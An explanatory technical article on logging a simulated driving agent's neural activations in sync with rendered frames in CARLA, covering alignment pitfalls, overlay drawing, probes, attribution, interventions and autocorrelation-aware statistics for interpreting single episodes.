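# Reading an agent's internal activations alongside the frames of an episode

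## What is recorded, and what the recording is meant to explain

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about an environment and returns an action. Many agents are neural networks, which turn incoming numbers into an action by passing them through layers of simple units that each output a number. Researchers often train and test agents in simulators, such as video games or artificial traffic, where crashes do no damage and researchers can repeat the same situation whenever they want.

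An episode is one run of an agent, from the reset of the environment to its termination. At each step, the simulator can draw a rendered frame, which is a picture for people to watch. A researcher can also save the activations, which are the numbers that the units inside the network output at that step. An overlay shows activations, or quantities computed from them, on or beside the frames. People make overlays to find out why the agent braked, turned or jumped when it did.

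Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, released trained game-playing agents along with software that makes movies of every unit's activation next to the game. In one of these movies, they found a unit that responded to submarines in the game Seaquest. They then searched the agent's inputs for the image patches that excited this unit most, and found that those patches showed submarines. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses much the same layout for an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, showing its moves above a heat map with one row per decision and one column per shape or bucket.

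### One step at a red light

In one example, a simulated car is approaching a vehicle stopped at a red light. At step $t$, the simulator holds a state $s_t$, which contains everything it needs to compute what happens next, including each vehicle's position and speed, the colour of the light, and the seconds left until the light changes. The simulator uses this state to produce an observation $o_t$, the network's input, which might be a camera image and the car's own speed. The network computes its activations $h_t$ from the observation, and its last layer outputs an action $u_t$, such as 40% brake. The simulator applies the action to produce the next state $s_{t+1}$, in which the car is a little slower and closer to the vehicle in front.

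$$s_t \rightarrow o_t \rightarrow h_t \rightarrow u_t \rightarrow s_{t+1}$$

An activation trace is the curve of one unit's value across all the steps, which a researcher can plot under the video of the drive.

The rendered frame is not part of this chain. The simulator draws it from $s_t$ for human viewers, often from a viewpoint behind the car, and it may contain more or less than the observation does. In the Atari games that Such and colleagues used, the frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, while the network receives the last four frames in grey at 84 by 84. The true state is the console's memory, which is 1,024 bits. The frame and the observation differ even more for a simulated pendulum, where the network receives only three numbers (the sine and cosine of the angle, and the speed of rotation). *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes a viewer for such cases, in which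 clicking on a step in the plot of those numbers brings up the matching image.

The difference can mislead a viewer badly. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, trained an agent for the table-tennis game Pong on the pixel-by-pixel difference between successive frames. A paddle that stands still subtracts to zero, so the observation contained no paddle, although anyone watching the screen could see it. Sometimes a slow ball disappeared in the same way. A car with this kind of input, waiting at the red light behind the other vehicle, would receive a nearly blank image. An overlay on the rendered frame would show a lamp and a vehicle that were not in the observation. (Pairing the right frame with the wrong step's activations does similar damage.)

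Four more pieces of vocabulary describe the network itself. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent receives to a probability for each possible action; in the scene, it might give braking a probability of 0.9. A value function is the agent's estimate of future reward, where reward is the score that the designers attach to each step. In the standard form that Deshpande and Schneider set out, the quantity to estimate is the return

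$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i ,$$

with $r_i$ the reward at step $i$, $T$ the last step, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Some agents output a value estimate next to the action, and a plot of it may dip as the car closes on the stopped vehicle, before the brake moves.

Networks that take images usually begin with convolutional layers. These slide a small filter across the image and output a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A channel that responds to small red discs would have high activations at the lamp, and because the grid keeps the layout of the image, a researcher can overlay it on the observation. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a set of activations that it carries from one step to the next, so that $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$ as well as on $o_t$. If a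 truck blocks the lamp for a second, the hidden state may still encode that the light was red.

### Three questions in one picture

Suppose an overlay shows one unit's activation rising from 0.1 to 0.9 in the half second before the car brakes at a red light. The recording supports at most a weak version of the claim that the network detected the light. It does not show that the braking depended on this detection, or that the car would have driven on without it, though viewers will tend to conclude all three.

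"Registered" here means only that the activations carry information about the light, so that somebody who saw only $h_t$ could name its colour more often than by guessing. A single unit's trace only hints at this, partly because one unit often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, describes this problem. The unit in the overlay might respond to red lamps and also to brick walls.

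A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is one attempt to get round this. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. They hope that each feature will stand for one thing, so that "red lamp" and "brick wall" get separate features. After training, people or another program name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learned list is not the only possible one, because different sparse lists can do about equally well at the training objective.

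A probe is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the scene or the plan from $h_t$. It directly measures what can be worked out from the activations. For the red light, the researcher would save activations from thousands of steps, label each step with the lamp's colour (which the simulator records), fit the probe, and test it on episodes not used for fitting. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained probes to predict which cell of an 8-by-8 grid around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and counted only the improvement over that baseline. This seems the right comparison, because finding a property in the activations shows little about what the network has computed if the property can be read directly from the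 observation.

Information can be present in the activations without affecting the action. Joshi and colleagues, writing about language models, treat an accurate probe as evidence that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects, using both probes and patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching did change the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count.

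The usual tool for finding what the braking depended on is attribution, an estimate of how much each activation or input region contributed to a given output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the brake output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. A saliency map shows these values as a heat map over the observation. If the map is hot at the lamp, small changes there would change the brake output.

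The same calculation works on the inside of a network. For features from an SAE, *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i),$$

where $f$ is the output in question, $z_i$ is the feature's activation in this scene and $\bar{z}_i$ is its mean. With invented numbers: if a "red lamp" feature stands at 0.9 against a mean of 0.2, and each unit of it adds 0.3 to the brake output, its attribution is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, about a fifth of full braking.

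The weakness of attribution is that it is computed without changing anything in the episode. The gradient $\partial f/\partial z_i$ describes the effect of tiny changes around the present situation, while the viewer is asking about a large one, from a red lamp to a green one. If the brake output is already at its maximum, tiny changes to the lamp don't move it and the attribution is zero, even if a green lamp would have released the brake entirely. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output, and that some barely react when the network's parameters change. Attribution is therefore useful for narrowing down where to look, but it is weak evidence of what the car would have done.

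To learn what made the car brake, somebody has to intervene, which means deliberately changing the scene or an activation and checking whether the output changes. A counterfactual scene is a copy of the original with only one thing changed. One copy turns the lamp green and leaves the stopped vehicle where it is. If the car still brakes, the vehicle was enough to make it brake. Another copy keeps the lamp red and removes the vehicle, to test whether the lamp is enough. The original trace can't separate these cases because the red lamp and the vehicle were both present throughout. An activation that rises before braking also may not be a cause of it.

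Researchers change the activations themselves in two main ways. Ablation removes a unit or feature, for instance by setting it to zero, to test whether the car still stops. Steering raises or lowers a feature by a chosen amount. Joshi and colleagues write it as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction among the activations and $\alpha$ is the strength. Raising the "red lamp" feature on an empty road with a green light would show whether it can produce braking, but not whether it normally does. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as proof that the behaviour can be controlled through the feature, not that the network ordinarily computes with it. An ablation that leaves the braking unchanged is ambiguous too, since other units may do the same job.

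Jeon and colleagues, for example, shifted the activations for one nearby vehicle so that a probe would place that vehicle's future position elsewhere, then used another probe to read the car's own plan. The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network that imitates recorded drivers, in 37 of 58 for one that learned by trial and error in the simulator, and in 40 of 64 for a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles together. This is causal evidence that the shifted activations affect the decoded plan, but the plan was only read by a probe, and no car drove the new route.

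Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder. The bottom rung is association (does the activation go with braking?), the middle rung is intervention (does changing the activation change braking, on average?), and the top rung is the counterfactual (would changing the activation have changed the braking in this particular case?). They regard counterfactual evidence as mostly out of reach for language models because it requires saying exactly what stays fixed. A simulator makes part of this easier. If a researcher can reload $s_t$ and reuse the same random numbers, the second run differs from the original only in the chosen change and its effects.

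What an intervention can show depends on whether the test runs in closed or open loop. In closed loop, the agent's actions change what it sees next. For example, braking early leaves a wider gap, so the vehicle ahead appears smaller in the next observation. In open loop, researchers score the outputs on recorded data, so the next image is the same whatever the network does. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested their driving planner in open loop, on road recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. An intervention in that setting can show that the planned path bends or slows, but determining whether the car would have stopped in time requires a closed-loop test.

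### Why anyone looks at a single episode

Most evaluations of driving agents rely on averages over thousands of scenes, and an agent can score well on average for a bad reason. For example, a driver that stops at red lights only because the vehicle ahead has stopped will score perfectly until it is first in the queue. Jeon and colleagues make this point more generally about the rule "follow the lead vehicle at a safe distance", which works in most scenes but is unsafe in rare ones. They also found that their own drivers depended on other vehicles. When they removed all other traffic from the simulation, the drivers left the road more often and made worse progress towards the goal, although an empty road should be easier.

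Failures are also rare and brief. The driver that learned by trial and error covered 99% of the distance to its goals, and it had so few collisions that Jeon and colleagues had to leave much of their map of pre-crash activity blank for lack of samples. In the crashes they did collect, the probe's signal for the vehicle about to be hit became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last ten steps, or one second. Their recorded scenes last nine seconds, so averaging over a whole scene would mix that second with eight others in which little of interest happened.

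They found the pattern by aligning many crashes at the moment of impact, so it is also an average, but one taken over the right second. Watching one episode might lead a researcher to suspect which second that is and which activations to follow through it. One episode can't show how often the same thing happens in other episodes.

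## Recording a driving episode so that frames and activations match

Aligning many crashes at the moment of impact only works if every saved activation has the correct timestamp. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, or about 0.7 metres per step in a simulator that runs at 20 steps per second. If the activations are four steps out of sync with the frames, the overlay puts each event about 2.8 metres from where it happened.

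A logging offset between frames and activations can also make the network seem to predict events or react late, depending on the offset's direction. Suppose a traffic light turns red and a unit's activation jumps on the same step. If the overlay shows the jump beside a frame from two steps earlier, the light in the frame is still green, and the network seems to have predicted the change. If the frame comes from two steps later, the light has already been red for two steps, and the network seems slow to react.

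### The logging loop

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, has a server that runs the simulated world and a client that requests sensor data and sends driving commands. Here, the client is the researcher's script, which contains the neural network. By default, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, and each step covers as much simulated time as the server took to compute it.

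To get a usable recording, a researcher changes both settings. In synchronous mode, the server computes one step when the client sends a "tick", then waits for the next tick. With a fixed time step, every tick moves the simulated clock forward by the same amount. At 0.05 seconds per tick, 20 ticks make one simulated second. Even if the network takes three real seconds to make a decision, the car doesn't move in the meantime.

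Camera images arrive separately from the tick, through a function that runs whenever the camera has new data. According to CARLA's *Sensors and data*, every sensor packet includes a frame number, a timestamp in simulated seconds since the start of the episode, and the sensor's position and orientation. The script uses the frame number to match packets to steps.

The activations come from a hook, which is a function that runs each time a chosen layer produces its output. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, lets a researcher attach one without changing the network. The whole loop, in pseudocode:

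```
set synchronous mode on, time step 0.05 s
reload the world; seed the traffic and the policy
policy_cam and view_cam each put packets in their own queue
hook on the chosen layer: append copy(output) to captured

function take(queue, frame):
    repeat
        packet = queue.get(timeout = 5 s)
    until packet.frame >= frame
    if packet.frame > frame: stop with an error
    return packet

memory = policy.initial_memory()
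frame = world.tick()
for t = 0, 1, 2, ... until the episode ends:
    image = take(policy_cam.queue, frame)
    view  = take(view_cam.queue, frame)
    obs   = preprocess(image, speed of the car at this frame)
    captured  = []
    memory_in = copy(memory)
    action, memory = policy(obs, memory)
    save(episode, t, frame, view, obs,
         memory_in, captured, memory, action)
    car.apply(action)
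    frame = world.tick()
save the picture for the last frame, with no action
```

The hook has to copy the layer's output because many networks save memory by letting the next operation overwrite that output in place, often by setting its negative values to zero. A hook that keeps only a reference to the output will then hold the overwritten numbers.

The `take` function is stricter than the short example in CARLA's documentation, which ticks the server and then takes the next image in the queue. That works as long as the queue is empty before each tick. If one old image remains, perhaps because the camera started before the client switched to synchronous mode, the example will pair every later step with the image from the step before, without raising an error. The *carla sensors* code in ALF, a library for training agents by trial and error, has a similar safeguard. It compares the current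 frame number with the number on the last packet, because some sensors may receive nothing on a given tick.

The timeout guards against a different failure, in which the client waits for an image while the server waits for a tick. This can happen when a camera runs more slowly than the simulation. The example camera in CARLA's documentation takes one picture per simulated second, so at 20 steps per simulated second, a script that waited for an image after every tick without a timeout would soon hang permanently.

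All of this assumes that the frame number on an image is correct, which may not be true in older versions of CARLA. CARLA's *Releases* lists, among the changes in version 0.9.16, a fix for camera images whose frame number, timestamp and position did not match the picture the server had sent. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) dates that version to September 2025. CARLA's branch for the newer Unreal Engine 5 had its 0.10.0 release earlier, in December 2024. In March 2026, *fix(sensors): port camera, semantic tag, and bbox fixes from ue4-dev* (youtalk, 2026) proposed the same fix for that branch, and CARLA's development changelog now lists it among the changes since 0.10.0. Matching frame numbers are therefore not enough for a recording from an older version, and the researcher should run the marker test described below.

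### What goes wrong when the server does not wait

In asynchronous mode, the simulation keeps running while the network computes. If the time step is fixed at 0.05 simulated seconds, the server needs 10 milliseconds to compute a step, and the network needs 40 milliseconds to choose an action, then four steps, or 0.2 simulated seconds, pass during each decision. At 14 metres per second, the car is 2.8 metres past its position in the frame by the time the brake command reaches it.

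A constant delay would be manageable, but this one depends on how busy the computer is. It also depends on the logging, because copying activations off the graphics card and writing them to disk slows the client. Recording therefore changes how the car drives, whereas in synchronous mode it only makes the experiment take longer.

According to CARLA's documentation, a slow client will receive more data than it can handle, and some will be "lost or mixed". With several sensors, it becomes impossible to tell whether their data come from the same moment. Camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late because the graphics card produces them. A script that reads the latest speed and the latest image may therefore build an observation from readings taken about 0.1 seconds apart.

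The computer's own clock can't be used to match frames and activations afterwards either. In morte2025, *Simulator time is faster*, a user of version 0.9.16 reports that the simulation ran much faster than real time. In other set-ups it runs slower. If the agent consists of several programs that exchange messages through ROS, a common framework for robot software, they can share simulated time instead. CARLA's *ROS Bridge Sensors* describes a clock that the server publishes from simulation time and updates every frame.

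Synchronous mode requires a fixed time step, because otherwise a slow client produces very long steps, and CARLA's physics cannot run properly on steps longer than 0.1 seconds. Only one client should send ticks, since the server treats every tick as if it came from the same client. The Traffic Manager, which drives the other cars, must also be in synchronous mode.

### Slips that remain in a synchronous loop

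The most common mistake is an offset of one step between frames and activations. If the observation $o_t$ comes from frame $n$, the effect of the action $u_t$ first appears in frame $n+1$, so the script has to save before it ticks. If it ticks first and then saves "the current image", it pairs each activation with the result of the action that activation led to.

The simulator can also add a step of delay. CARLA (2020) explains that before version 0.9.11, the client worked from the previous frame's information. Since then, the server has processed the client's input just before the physics, so a command affects the next frame. The same script can therefore have different timing on different versions. CARLA's development version can report the control that a vehicle last applied. Saving this on every frame lets a researcher compare it with the command the network sent, which is safer than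 working out the timing from the pipeline.

Action repeat causes larger errors. To save computation, many agents choose an action only every few steps and hold it in between. If the agent decides every fourth step, 200 frames contain 50 decisions. A script that pairs the 50th activation with the 50th frame matches an activation from 10 seconds with a frame from 2.5 seconds. The fix is to save the frame number with each decision and to draw the trace as a staircase that stays flat until the next one. A smooth line between decisions would show values that the network never computed.

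Some agents, like the Atari players described earlier, receive a stack of recent images. Their activations at step $t$ also depend on the world at $t-1$, $t-2$ and $t-3$. If a truck hides the red lamp, a unit may stay high for another three steps because the lamp is still in the older images, and a viewer might mistake this for memory. With an action repeat of four and one stored image per decision, the oldest image is 12 simulator steps, or 0.6 seconds, old. A car at 50 km/h travels 8.3 metres in that time.

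The log should therefore keep the whole stack, and the display should show it, at least as a strip of small pictures. If there is room for only one frame, the newest is usually the best choice. Such and colleagues compared the first-layer weights on present and past frames and found that networks trained with gradients (by small corrections to the weights) tended to put more weight on the present frame. Networks trained by an evolutionary method, which keeps the best of many random variations, did not have this preference.

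With a recurrent network, the script's `memory` variable holds the previous step's state before the network runs and the new state afterwards. Pairing the old value with the current frame delays the memory trace by one step, and a probe trained on those pairs would learn to describe the previous scene. The pseudocode saves both values because the old one is needed to rerun the step and the new one belongs beside the current frame.

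A hook can also run more than once per frame. The Sokoban player discussed later updates its memory several times before each move, and a driving network may pass three camera images through the same layer. If the hook overwrites its last value, only the final pass is kept. If it adds every value to one long list, positions in the list stop matching frame numbers. Emptying `captured` before each decision and numbering the passes within that decision avoids both problems.

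By default, CARLA also splits each simulation step into at most ten physics steps, none longer than 0.01 seconds, so a 0.05-second step contains five. A collision logged at frame $n$ may have happened up to 0.05 seconds before the picture, and no activation exists for the time in between.

The timestamp restarts with each episode, so every saved row also needs an episode number. At each reset, the script has to empty the image queues and the frame stack and return the memory to its starting value, or the first activations of the new drive will partly reflect the last one. Some training software resets the environment automatically and returns the first image of the new episode in place of the final image of the old one, which loses the most important image for someone studying crashes. The opening steps can also be odd because the car starts in the air. Since version 0.9.14, CARLA's automatic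 starting points have been half a metre above the road (before that, three metres), and an object takes about six steps to fall half a metre.

### How much to store, and what existing tools save

A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 outputs 65,536 numbers per step, which take up 262,144 bytes as 32-bit numbers. At 20 steps per second, recording this one layer takes about 315 MB per minute of driving, or 19 GB per hour. Saving only each channel's average reduces this to 0.3 MB per minute, but loses the information about where in the image the channel was active.

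Uncompressed pictures are larger still. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels takes 1.44 MB, or 1.7 GB a minute. Ordinary video compression is fine for the viewer's pictures, but the observations need a format that preserves every number exactly. Colour observations of 256 by 256 pixels come to about 236 MB a minute before lossless compression. If the log has exact observations and the memory from before each update, a researcher can run the network again later and collect activations from any layer, including layers nobody thought of during the drive. For most projects, this is probably better than storing activations, apart from a few for checking.

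The Atari Model Zoo is a public collection of similar logs. It covers agents from seven learning algorithms on 55 games. Some were imported, and Such and colleagues trained the others, with at least three training runs each. They then ran every released agent for 2,500 steps and saved the colour frames, the stacked observations, the console's memory and the outputs of hidden layers. People can study these recordings without running an agent. Testing the effect of changing an activation requires running the network again, but the software makes this easy, since one line of code loads an agent and plays the game.

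Their viewer can also draw each step as a dot on a map, with steps that have similar console memory close together. Clicking on a dot opens the matching frame. This is a quicker way to find similar moments in different episodes than scrolling through video.

Vizarel, a system built by Deshpande and Schneider, records episodes using two extra lines in the training script. One starts the logger, and the other passes it the data at each step. A separate thread writes the data to disk, so training hardly slows down. A user picks an episode by number and moves to a frame, and the plots of state, action and reward update to match. A designer who has split the reward into parts, such as progress and comfort, can plot each part separately. Saliency maps were still planned, and the prototype had no view for hidden activations, so a researcher who wanted to use it for the red-light scene would have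 to write one.

### Drawing a channel on the picture

Suppose the observation is 256 by 256 pixels and the chosen layer has channels of 32 by 32. To draw a channel as a heat map, the software enlarges it eightfold in each dimension. It can give each value a flat 8-by-8 block or blend neighbouring values smoothly. Smooth blending looks better, but it can suggest that the network located the lamp to within a pixel. Flat blocks show the channel's actual resolution, which is one value for every 8-by-8 block of pixels.

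Next, the heat map has to land on the right part of the picture. Say the camera image is 800 by 600, and the preprocessing cuts off the top 120 rows before squeezing the remaining 800 by 480 pixels into the square observation. A point $(x, y)$ in the observation then belongs at

$$X = \tfrac{800}{256}\,x, \qquad Y = 120 + \tfrac{480}{256}\,y$$

in the camera image. A lamp at $y = 64$ belongs at $Y = 240$. Software that stretches the heat map over the whole picture will put it at 150, which is 90 pixels too high and perhaps on a building.

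No such formula exists for a second camera behind the car, because the right position in its image also depends on how far away each object is. CARLA's rigid attachment keeps the camera fixed to the car, but its attachment for filming smooths the camera's movements, so the view shifts relative to the car when it brakes or swerves. The simplest option is to draw the heat map on the observation and show the outside view next to it.

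The heat map also says little about how much of the image each unit can see. A unit's receptive field is the area of the input that can affect it, and it grows from layer to layer. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ pixels wide that move $s_l$ positions at a time, the field's width $r_l$ and the spacing $j_l$ between neighbouring fields follow from

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l ,$$

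starting from $r_0 = j_0 = 1$. The Atari networks have filters 8, 4 and 3 wide, which in the standard version of this design move 4, 2 and 1 positions at a time. The fields are therefore 8, 20 and 36 pixels wide. A unit in the third layer can see a square of 36 by 36 pixels in an observation of 84 by 84.

If the layers add no padding, the third layer's grid is 7 by 7, and an overlay that stretches it over the observation draws each unit as a block only 12 pixels wide. Blocks near the edges are also misplaced. The leftmost unit's field runs from the image's edge to pixel 36, so its centre is at pixel 18, but the stretched block is centred at pixel 6. On the original frame, that error is about 23 pixels, a seventh of the screen's width. The middle block is correctly placed, so checking the overlay against an object in the centre won't reveal the problem.

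One remedy is to place each block at the true centre of its unit's receptive field. Another is to draw the whole field as an outline when the viewer points at a unit. Even the outline shows only the part of the image the unit could have responded to. A layer that connects every unit to the whole image has no spatial layout to draw, so its units can only appear as traces under the video.

Colour can mislead as much as position. For example, a channel might peak at 0.02 on an empty road and at 0.90 in front of a red lamp. If the software divides each frame by its own maximum, both peaks appear in the brightest red, and the channel seems always active. Dividing by the episode's maximum correctly leaves the empty road almost dark. But if the channel reaches 9.0 once, in a crash at the end, the lamp will appear at a tenth of full brightness and a viewer may miss it.

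A reasonable compromise is to set full brightness at a value that the channel exceeds in only 1% of cases, and to use that setting for all the episodes being compared. Scaling each frame separately is still useful for finding where in the image a channel is strongest, but it is unsuitable for a video meant to show when a channel became active. With either method, the colour bar should be labelled with numerical values.

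### Two checks on the log

A researcher can check the log by rerunning the network on each step's saved observation and `memory_in`, then comparing the new action and activations with the recorded ones. The network must run in the same mode as during the drive, with any training-time randomness, such as dropout, turned off. If the policy samples its actions, the researcher should compare the action probabilities instead of the sampled actions.

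Tiny differences come from rounding, particularly on graphics cards. Larger ones mean the log contains an error, usually because an observation was saved with lossy compression, the memory was saved after the update instead of before it, or a hook kept a reference to values that later changed.

This check is nearly useless on a straight, empty road, because consecutive observations are much alike and lead to almost the same action. The researcher should therefore choose stretches where the car brakes or turns, and also run the check with the observations shifted by one step. If the shift doesn't make the match clearly worse, the check can't detect a one-step misalignment on that stretch.

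Replaying observations cannot test whether the viewer's picture matches the activations, because that picture never enters the network. To test this, the researcher makes a marker frame by placing a large white board in front of the car for a single known tick. The board should appear in the viewer's picture and in the observation with the same frame number, and the activations saved with that number should change sharply. If the network takes four stacked images, the activations should stay disturbed for four decisions, and in a recurrent network they may stay disturbed longer. If the agent repeats its actions, the board must appear on a frame that the network reads.

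The board must exist in the simulator. Painting an image white inside the client would skip the cameras and queues, where many of the delays arise. It is worth doing this once near the start and once near the end of a test drive, since a constant lag points to a delay in the pipeline, and a growing lag points to lost frames or miscounted decisions. (The drive itself is no use for anything else, as the board may well make the car brake.)

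Lags of this kind also occur outside CARLA. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *The simulation time is desynchronized with the playback time*, a user of the robot simulator Isaac Sim 5.0.0 reports that rendered output always arrived two frames late. Another user had found the same problem two years earlier.

### Running the same drive again

The methods so far rerun the network on saved inputs. To test a counterfactual scene, a researcher has to replay the simulation itself, and CARLA offers two easily confused ways to do this.

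CARLA's recorder saves the states of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and plays them back. *Release 0.9.4* (2019) introduced it to help users find out why an agent crashed, and they can also resume the simulation from a chosen moment in the recording. The recorder is useful for filming a drive again from a better angle, but it does not save activations, and the images it produces may differ from the ones the network received. Recordings on the Unreal Engine 5 branch did not include the weather until after version 0.10.0, so a drive recorded in rain could be replayed without it. If the time step varied in the original drive, the replay has to estimate positions between the recorded moments. The replayed frames can also end up one step out of alignment, because the server needs a tick to process the replay command before the first recorded frame appears.

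The other method is to rerun the simulation from the same starting point and rely on it to behave identically. Chance and Ghobrial (2021) tested this with scenes of cars and pedestrians and found that CARLA was not deterministic. In some conditions, positions in repeated runs differed from their average by up to 59 centimetres, which is most of the distance a car travels in one simulation step at 50 km/h. The differences stayed within 1 centimetre only if the computer was at no more than 75% capacity and the run ended at the first collision.

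A few months later, CARLA (2021) announced that collisions in version 0.9.12 were fully deterministic under certain conditions. According to the current documentation, users should set synchronous mode and a fixed time step before loading the world, reload the world for every repetition, and send commands in batches, since an overloaded server can lose single commands. The documentation's example also gives the Traffic Manager a fixed seed. The claim of determinism comes from the developers, and it covers the simulator but not the network, whose rounding can vary between runs. Before changing the lamp to green, a researcher should therefore run the unchanged scene twice and compare the car's position at every frame. If the two runs differ by half a metre before the lamp comes into view, a half-metre difference after changing the lamp can't be attributed to the change.

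## Why an activation that rises before braking may not cause it

An overlay can suggest the wrong cause even when the log is correctly aligned and the simulator repeats a scene exactly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 frames from a simulated drive contain a red light. A lead vehicle (one directly ahead of the car) appears in 160 of those 200 frames and in 80 of the other 800. One unit in the network detects only lead vehicles, so it fires in all 240 frames that contain one.

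A researcher who doesn't know this sees a unit that fires in 80% of red-light frames and 10% of the rest. Its firing correlates with the red light at 0.66 and correctly indicates whether the light is red in 880 of the 1,000 frames, so on video it would look like a red-light detector that makes a few mistakes.

### Splitting the frames, then removing the light

The simulator records where every vehicle is, so the researcher can split the frames by whether a lead vehicle was present and count again.

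| Frames in which the unit fires | Red light | No red light |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle | 160 of 160 | 80 of 80 |
| No lead vehicle | 0 of 40 | 0 of 720 |

Within each row, the light makes no difference. The apparent response to red arose only because vehicles tend to queue at red lights.

This test needs only the log, but it depends heavily on the 40 frames that show a red light and no lead vehicle. If there had been a lead vehicle at every red light, the log would contain no evidence of how the unit responds to a red light without one. The split also tests only explanations that someone has thought of and recorded. If all 240 lead vehicles had their brake lamps on, the same table would fit a unit that detects brake lamps.

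Removing the light is a stronger test. The researcher takes the 160 frames that contain both a red light and a lead vehicle, redraws each one without the light, and runs the network on them. The unit still fires in all 160. When the researcher instead removes the vehicle and keeps the light, the unit doesn't fire in any of them. Each edit changes only one thing, so whatever else usually appears with a red light can't explain the difference.

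The lead vehicle has to stay where it is during this test. If the researcher instead turned the light green ten seconds earlier and let the simulation run, the lead vehicle would drive off and the unit would stay inactive. The light would then seem to control the unit, but it would do so only by making the lead vehicle move. The network might contain nothing that responds to the light.

None of this shows what makes the car brake. Suppose braking depends on another unit, which responds to how quickly the gap ahead is closing. Both units rise as the car approaches a stopped vehicle. Ablating the lead-vehicle unit leaves the brake output exactly as it was, while ablating the closing-gap unit releases the brake. The lead-vehicle unit predicts braking well and has no effect on it. (The "car ahead" feature in the GTRS planner, discussed later, raises the same question in a real network.)

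An activation can come before braking without causing it. The lead-vehicle unit might fire when the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, while the closing-gap unit, which triggers the brakes, reaches its threshold at 25 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 15 metres between those points in about 1.1 seconds. The lead-vehicle unit would therefore rise about a second before the brakes at every stop, only because it responds at a greater distance.

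### Neighbouring frames are nearly copies

At 20 frames per second, the 200 red-light frames add up to ten seconds, which could be a single stop. Counting them as 200 separate pieces of evidence would be a serious mistake.

The usual measure of this problem is the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and the same series shifted by one frame. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula that the statistician M. S. Bartlett proposed in 1935. For two series of $N$ frames with lag-one autocorrelations $r_x$ and $r_y$, the effective number of independent observations is

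$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1 - r_x r_y}{1 + r_x r_y}.$$

If both values are 0.98, then $r_x r_y$ is 0.9604, and 600 frames carry about as much evidence on a correlation as 12 independent frames (600 × 0.0396 / 1.9604). With 12 independent frames, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual 5% significance test, compared with 0.08 for 600.

Recording more frames per second doesn't help. Doubling the rate gives 1,200 frames, but it also raises the correlation between neighbouring frames from 0.98 to 0.99, so the formula again gives 12. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) explains, for weather data, that a whole series is essentially a single observation when the autocorrelation approaches 1. The researcher needs more stops, preferably from separate episodes.

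Bartlett's formula assumes that each value depends only on the one before it plus fresh noise, and that the two series are unrelated. It is therefore better for testing whether a match could be chance than for measuring the strength of a real relationship. A trace that stays flat and then jumps once at a red light does not fit the first assumption well, so the 12 is only a rough guide.

Afyouni and colleagues used brain scans to show how autocorrelation can make unrelated signals appear correlated. They correlated the signal from one region of a person's brain with the signals from 114 regions of another person's brain. The two people were scanned separately and at rest, so about 5% of the correlations should have been significant at the 5% level by chance. Without a correction for autocorrelation, about 35% were significant. With Afyouni and colleagues' correction, which is more general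 than Bartlett's, 2.6% were.

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about neurons that supposedly encode action values, the estimated worth of each available choice. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* describes a simulation in which neurons' firing rates drifted slowly as the simulated animal learned. A standard analysis classified 43% of these neurons as representing action values, although the simulation never computed any. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* is more favourable to the idea of such neurons, but it also notes that a genuine correlation is hard to demonstrate when firing rates and action values both fluctuate slowly. Anyone who compares a unit's activation with an agent's value estimate faces the same difficulty, since both tend to change slowly during an episode.

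The critics in that dispute compared neural activity with behaviour from different sessions, where no real connection could exist. A researcher can run the same test on driving logs by correlating a unit's trace from one drive with the colour of the light in fifty others. If these mismatched pairs often reach 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 in the matching drive is little evidence of a real connection. For conversations with language models, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends combining an analytic correction with one based on resampling clusters of data, and trusting only findings that remain significant under both. In a driving study, the natural cluster is a whole episode.

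### When the action comes first

Braking lowers the speed reading that the network receives next. A unit that responds to low speed will therefore be active through most of each stop and will correlate with braking over the episode, even though the braking caused the activation.

The unit may also echo an action that the network has already chosen. A recurrent network can carry its last action forward in its hidden state, and some agents receive their last action as an input. If the car brakes for 40 steps in a row, a unit that copies the previous action will match the current one on every step except the first. Over a whole episode, it will look like an almost perfect braking unit.

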